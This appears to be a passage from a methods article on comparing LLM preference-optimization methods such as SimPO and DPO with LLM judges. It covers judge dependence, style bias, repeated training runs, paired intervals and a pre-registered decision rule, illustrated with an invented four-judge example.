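SimPO leads on AlpacaEval for all three models, while DPO leads on Arena-Hard for Llama and Gemma. Both of DPO's leads are within the margin of error: if the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference is 1.3 ± 3.1 points for Llama and 1.7 ± 3.5 for Gemma. The only clear result on Arena-Hard is for Mistral, where SimPO leads by 6.7 ± 2.5 points. A paired interval might be narrower, but computing it requires the verdicts on each prompt.

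For Llama, SimPO's AlpacaEval lead over DPO comes entirely from the correction for length. The uncorrected win rates were nearly equal, at 36.8% for DPO and 36.9% for SimPO, and DPO's answers were about 7% longer. Someone who values concise answers can reasonably prefer SimPO here. Arena-Hard scores were not corrected for length in this study.

The results also differ between laboratories. Gupta and colleagues followed Meng and colleagues' recipe for Llama-3-8B with PairRM, including the published DPO settings. SimPO led by 1.2 points on Arena-Hard in the original paper, but DPO led by 1.3 points in the later one. Differences this small can reverse without any change of judge or method.

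### Released models under newer judges

Meng and colleagues released their trained models, which let Qu and colleagues re-evaluate the ones built on the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has had no chat training. Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge because OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo that judged the original comparison. The table shows some of the scores on the first version of Arena-Hard. The last row is the model before preference training, when it had only learned to imitate example answers.

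| Method | GPT-4 Turbo (95% interval) | GPT-4.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 23.4% (21.6–25.4) | 20.1% (18.4–22.2) |
| IPO | 17.8% (16.0–19.5) | 13.4% (12.1–14.9) |
| DPO | 15.9% (14.1–18.1) | 16.3% (14.9–17.9) |
| CPO | 11.6% (10.4–13.2) | 22.4% (21.1–24.0) |
| Imitation only | 3.3% (2.6–4.0) | 26.4% (24.5–28.1) |

SimPO still led DPO in the second evaluation, but its lead shrank from 7.5 points to 3.8. The model without preference training went from last place to first, and CPO, another preference method, overtook SimPO. Of the 36 pairs among the nine models in both evaluations, 17 changed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.06. Leaving out the model without preference training raises tau to 0.36.

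The change of judge may not explain all of this. Qu and colleagues evaluated the released models, whose answers may differ from those GPT-4 Turbo judged in 2024. One model rose 23 points while most of the others moved by less than five, which suggests that something else may have changed, such as the prompt format or the way the model generated its answers. Having GPT-4.1 judge the original answers would isolate the judge's effect.

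Qu and colleagues also tested the models on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge. DPO scored 2.3% and SimPO 1.8%, each with a margin of error of 0.4 points. The prompts and the baseline had changed but the judge had not, so a new judge did not cause this reversal. The intervals also overlap, so there may be no reversal. The new baseline, OpenAI's o3-mini, beat these small models almost every time, which left little room to tell them apart.

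*Triple Preference Optimization* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o as the judge to re-evaluate the models that started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These models were trained on preference pairs picked by ArmoRM.

| Method | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 36.6% | 40.1% | +3.5 |
| SimPO | 36.5% | 35.1% | −1.4 |
| DPO | 35.2% | 40.9% | +5.7 |
| CPO | 30.9% | 35.6% | +4.7 |
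| SLiC-HF | 29.3% | 28.6% | −0.7 |
| ORPO | 28.2% | 34.8% | +6.6 |
| KTO | 27.3% | 34.7% | +7.4 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, SimPO went from leading DPO by 1.3 points to trailing it by 5.8. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the GPT-4o scores, but Arena-Hard margins of error at this level are usually about two points per model, so DPO's lead is probably more than noise. Scores rose by 3.7 points on average, which may mean that GPT-4o was less favourable to the baseline, but that would not explain why SimPO fell while DPO rose.

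Saeidi and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the new judge. To justify using GPT-4o, they had three volunteer researchers check 100 samples, and the volunteers agreed with GPT-4o more often than with GPT-4 Turbo. But all the answers in that check came from a model trained with the paper's own method, TPO, so it gives little evidence about whether GPT-4o is right to prefer DPO's answers to SimPO's.

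The same paper shows why one training run per method is not enough. The best version of TPO scored 42.4%, 1.5 points above DPO's 40.9%. The researchers then trained three versions again, processing the same total batch of examples in differently sized portions, which should hardly matter. The scores fell to 40.6%, 40.8% and 38.2%, all below DPO's score.

### Agreement about style

A result can also survive several judges because they share a preference. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges to rate answers on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness before giving an overall verdict. Most of the candidates were versions of Llama-3-8B with different kinds of further training. Across four judges, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation between a model's style score and its overall score was 0.999, compared with 0.88 for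 correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues then altered the answers of their top-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. The figures measure how much of its original score the model lost.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Blander wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison exaggerates the point somewhat, because a sarcastic rewrite changes every sentence while a false fact may change only one. The high correlation also does not prove that style determined the verdicts, since models that scored well on style tended to score well on correctness too. Still, a judge that takes off only 13% for a serious error in every answer is a poor test of whether an alignment method makes a model more truthful.

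In the same study, Arena-Hard scores for eight leading models correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two benchmarks that use reference answers. An alignment method could therefore raise a model's score on Arena-Hard, which is judged by a language model, without making the model more accurate.

These judges are now old, and Norman and colleagues' JudgeBench results show that the best current ones are much better at recognising correct answers. Judges can still share a preference, so a comparison of alignment methods needs some evidence that does not come from a judge.

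### Conclusions that held under a second measure

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-GRPO, a variant of the common training method GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. P-GRPO instead compares each reward with past rewards for users with similar tastes, so that hard-to-satisfy tastes do not count for less.

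P-GRPO won more often than GRPO when language models judged the answers. It also did better on a task that needs no judge: picking the film a user watched next from four options. A Qwen model trained with P-GRPO was right 65.8% of the time, against 63.8% with GRPO under the same settings, and it stayed ahead when the researchers added more options. The training rewards came from correct answers or similarity to reference texts, so the models did not learn directly from a judge's verdicts. A judge's preference for style could not have produced the two-point gap, though the result still needs a confidence interval and repeated training runs.

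Bhattacharjee and colleagues used three judges to test whether people who label preference data favour answers that agree with the user. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third. The direction was the same with the other two judges, and the third dataset still had the smallest gap.

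The main grader had also matched human labels on 92% of 299 examples and 93% of another 99. This finding concerns training data, but the same check works for comparing two alignment methods. The researchers relied on the direction of the effect and the position of the smallest gap, which are easier to reproduce than exact figures.

### Setting up the comparison

The following procedure compares two methods, X and Y, applied to the same starting model.

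1. Record the source of every training signal. List the models that wrote the training answers, the models or people that ranked them, and the labels that trained any reward model. For example, GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, the dataset that Meng and colleagues used for their base models, and its relative GPT-4 Turbo then judged the results. Using the same data for both methods limits the damage from preference leakage.

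2. Choose at least three judges before seeing any results, and fix their exact versions, prompts and settings. At least one must have no known link to the training signal of either method, and a general claim that X is better needs three such judges. One judge should be an open model whose weights the evaluator can keep. A judge that helped to choose the training settings should not be on the panel.

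3. Generate the answers once and store them. Every judge then compares X's answer directly with Y's, in both orders. This avoids the uncertainty in the re-evaluations above, where the answers may have changed along with the judge.

4. Compute paired intervals that treat each prompt as one unit, and train each method several times with different random seeds. Both methods should have the same number of tuning runs, on prompts that are not in the final test.

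5. Make a table that shows which method each judge puts ahead and by how much. Then leave out one judge at a time and recompute the average.

6. Have people compare the two answers on a random sample of prompts, without knowing which method produced which. Add a test that a program can score, such as maths problems, to detect abilities that the training has damaged.

7. Apply a decision rule written down before the first verdict.

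Repeated training is the most expensive step, but prompts cannot replace it. Suppose a new seed for either method shifts X's win rate over Y with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run per method, the margin of error from training alone is

1.96 × 1.5 × √2 = ±4.2 points

even with unlimited prompts. Five runs per method reduce it to ±1.9 points. An evaluator who can afford only one run may still report which of two particular models won, but not which method is better.

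The human sample can be fairly small because it is mainly meant to catch a large bias that the judges share. With 300 prompts, the margin of error is about ±5.7 points. That is too wide to confirm a four-point lead, but narrow enough to reveal a problem if people prefer Y on 58% of prompts while every judge prefers X. Using the human labels to correct the judges' errors requires separate error rates for X and Y.

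### A decision rule fixed in advance

A workable rule allows the claim that X beats Y if three conditions hold:

- Every unrelated judge gives X a win rate above 50%.
- The interval for the unrelated judges' average lies above 50%, and still does after leaving out any one of them.
- The human sample does not clearly favour Y.

If an unrelated judge's interval for X's win rate lies entirely below 50% while others clearly favour X, the methods' order depends on the judge. In all other cases, the comparison has not established a winner.

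Counting how many judges rank a method higher is not enough to show that it is better. If methods X and Y are equally good and three judges err independently, all three will still rank the same one higher a quarter of the time, and more often if they share errors.

Requiring a statistically significant win from every judge would be too strict. Suppose X's true win rate is 54% with each of three judges, and each estimate has a margin of ±3 points. Each judge would show a significant win about 74% of the time, so three independent judges would all show one only 41% of the time. Testing the average across judges avoids this problem, and the first condition keeps one judge's strong preference from hiding another's disagreement.

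### Three judges for X and one for Y

In this invented example, four judges compare the same answers from X and Y. Each win rate has a margin of ±3 points, which takes about 1,070 prompts. We assume that the margins include variation between training runs and that the human sample is inconclusive.

| Judge | Win rate of X | 95% interval | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 51–57% | 51.3% |
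| 2 | 53% | 50–56% | 51.7% |
| 3 | 55% | 52–58% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 46% | 43–49% | 54.0% |

Noise probably doesn't explain judge 4's result. The closest result, from judge 2, still differs by 7 points, and the margin for that difference is about ±4.2 points if the errors are independent. Judge 4 seems to apply a different standard or have a bias.

The average across all four judges is 52%, and its margin of error depends on how correlated the judges' errors are. If the errors were independent, the margin would be ±1.5 points and X's lead would be significant. With a correlation of 0.39, which Kohli found between judges on one dataset, the margin would be ±2.2 points and the lead would no longer be significant. Neither calculation shows the more important fact, that one judge clearly prefers Y.

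Suppose judge 4 or a closely related model ranked Y's training pairs, and the other judges have no link to either method. The rule then applies only to judges 1, 2 and 3. All three favour X, and their average is 54%, with a margin of error of at most ±3 points however strongly their errors correlate. Leaving out any one of them still gives an average of at least 53.5%, so X's lead remains significant.

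The evaluator may then write that X beat Y according to three judges with no known link to either method's training data, and that a fourth judge, related to Y's data, preferred Y. The evaluator should not omit the fourth result or say that bias caused it. When Li, Sun and colleagues tested DPO, switching the judge from one model's teacher to the other's changed the win rate by about 5 points, so one related judge might account for 2 or 3. Here the gap between judge 4 and the average of the others is 8 points, so a link through labels alone may explain only part of it. If judge 4 also wrote the answers that Y learned from, the link could explain the whole gap, since direct imitation produced a much larger effect.

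The evaluator can test this by retraining Y on pairs ranked by an unrelated model. If judge 4 then shifts towards X while the other judges barely change, the training data probably caused its preference. If it still prefers Y, the more likely cause is an effect of the method, such as shorter answers.

Now suppose judge 4 has no link to Y's training data. The evaluator then has no reason to set its verdict aside, so X fails the first condition. The evaluator can report that three of four judges preferred X, the fourth clearly preferred Y, and the ranking depends on the judge. X's majority and higher average don't justify calling it the better method.

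Human labels on the prompts where judge 4 disagrees with the others may show which standard people share. If the labels match judge 4's verdicts, the other judges were wrong. If people split as the judges do, the evaluator can describe the trade-off, for example that X's answers are more thorough and Y's are easier to read.

A fifth judge could still give a different result. If the judges are random draws from a larger, normally distributed population, the 95% range for one new judge is

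mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where k is the number of judges, s is the standard deviation of their win rates and t comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the four judges, this gives 52 ± 14.5%, so the next judge could strongly favour either method. Even the three judges that agree give 54 ± 5.0%, which includes a narrow win for Y. Real judges are not random draws, but the calculation shows how little a small panel can say about a judge outside it.

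### Reading a published comparison

The first thing to check is where the scores came from. Papers often copy older methods' scores from earlier work, and these are comparable only if the judge is the same. For example, a new method might score 39% on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, while its paper copies DPO's 35.2% from Meng and colleagues. The same DPO model scored 40.9% when GPT-4o judged it, so the new method is about two points behind, rather than almost four points ahead as the copied score suggests.

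A paper should list the judge's exact version next to its results, along with the models that wrote or ranked the training data. If the judge comes from the same family as any of those models, the paper should also include a result from an unrelated judge made by a different company.

The next step is to compare one method's lead over the other with the margin of error for that difference. Intervals around each method's score are useful, but they don't replace it. The margin may reflect only the choice of prompts, or it may also include variation between training runs. If each method was trained only once, a lead of one or two points is unproven, however many prompts the benchmark has.

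Researchers should also tune the established method as carefully as the new one, and report how many settings they tried for each and how they chose among them. DPO results at a single value of β are weak evidence that another method is better, because Qu and colleagues' scores changed so much with β. If researchers chose settings by their score on the test benchmark, the winner's reported lead is probably too large.

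Claims about accuracy, reasoning or safety need direct tests, because a higher win rate on open-ended prompts doesn't establish any of them. Maths can even get worse as the win rate rises, as it did with the SimPO models. Showing that a method improves on the starting model also doesn't show that it beats a rival method. A Gemma model trained with SimPO rose from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena, which is good evidence that users preferred it to the original, but not that they would prefer it to a model trained with DPO.

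Finally, it helps to check whether a paper has released the models' answers as well as the models, because a reader can use the answers to add a missing judge without repeating any training. For two methods and 500 prompts, judging each pair of answers in both orders takes only 1,000 verdicts.
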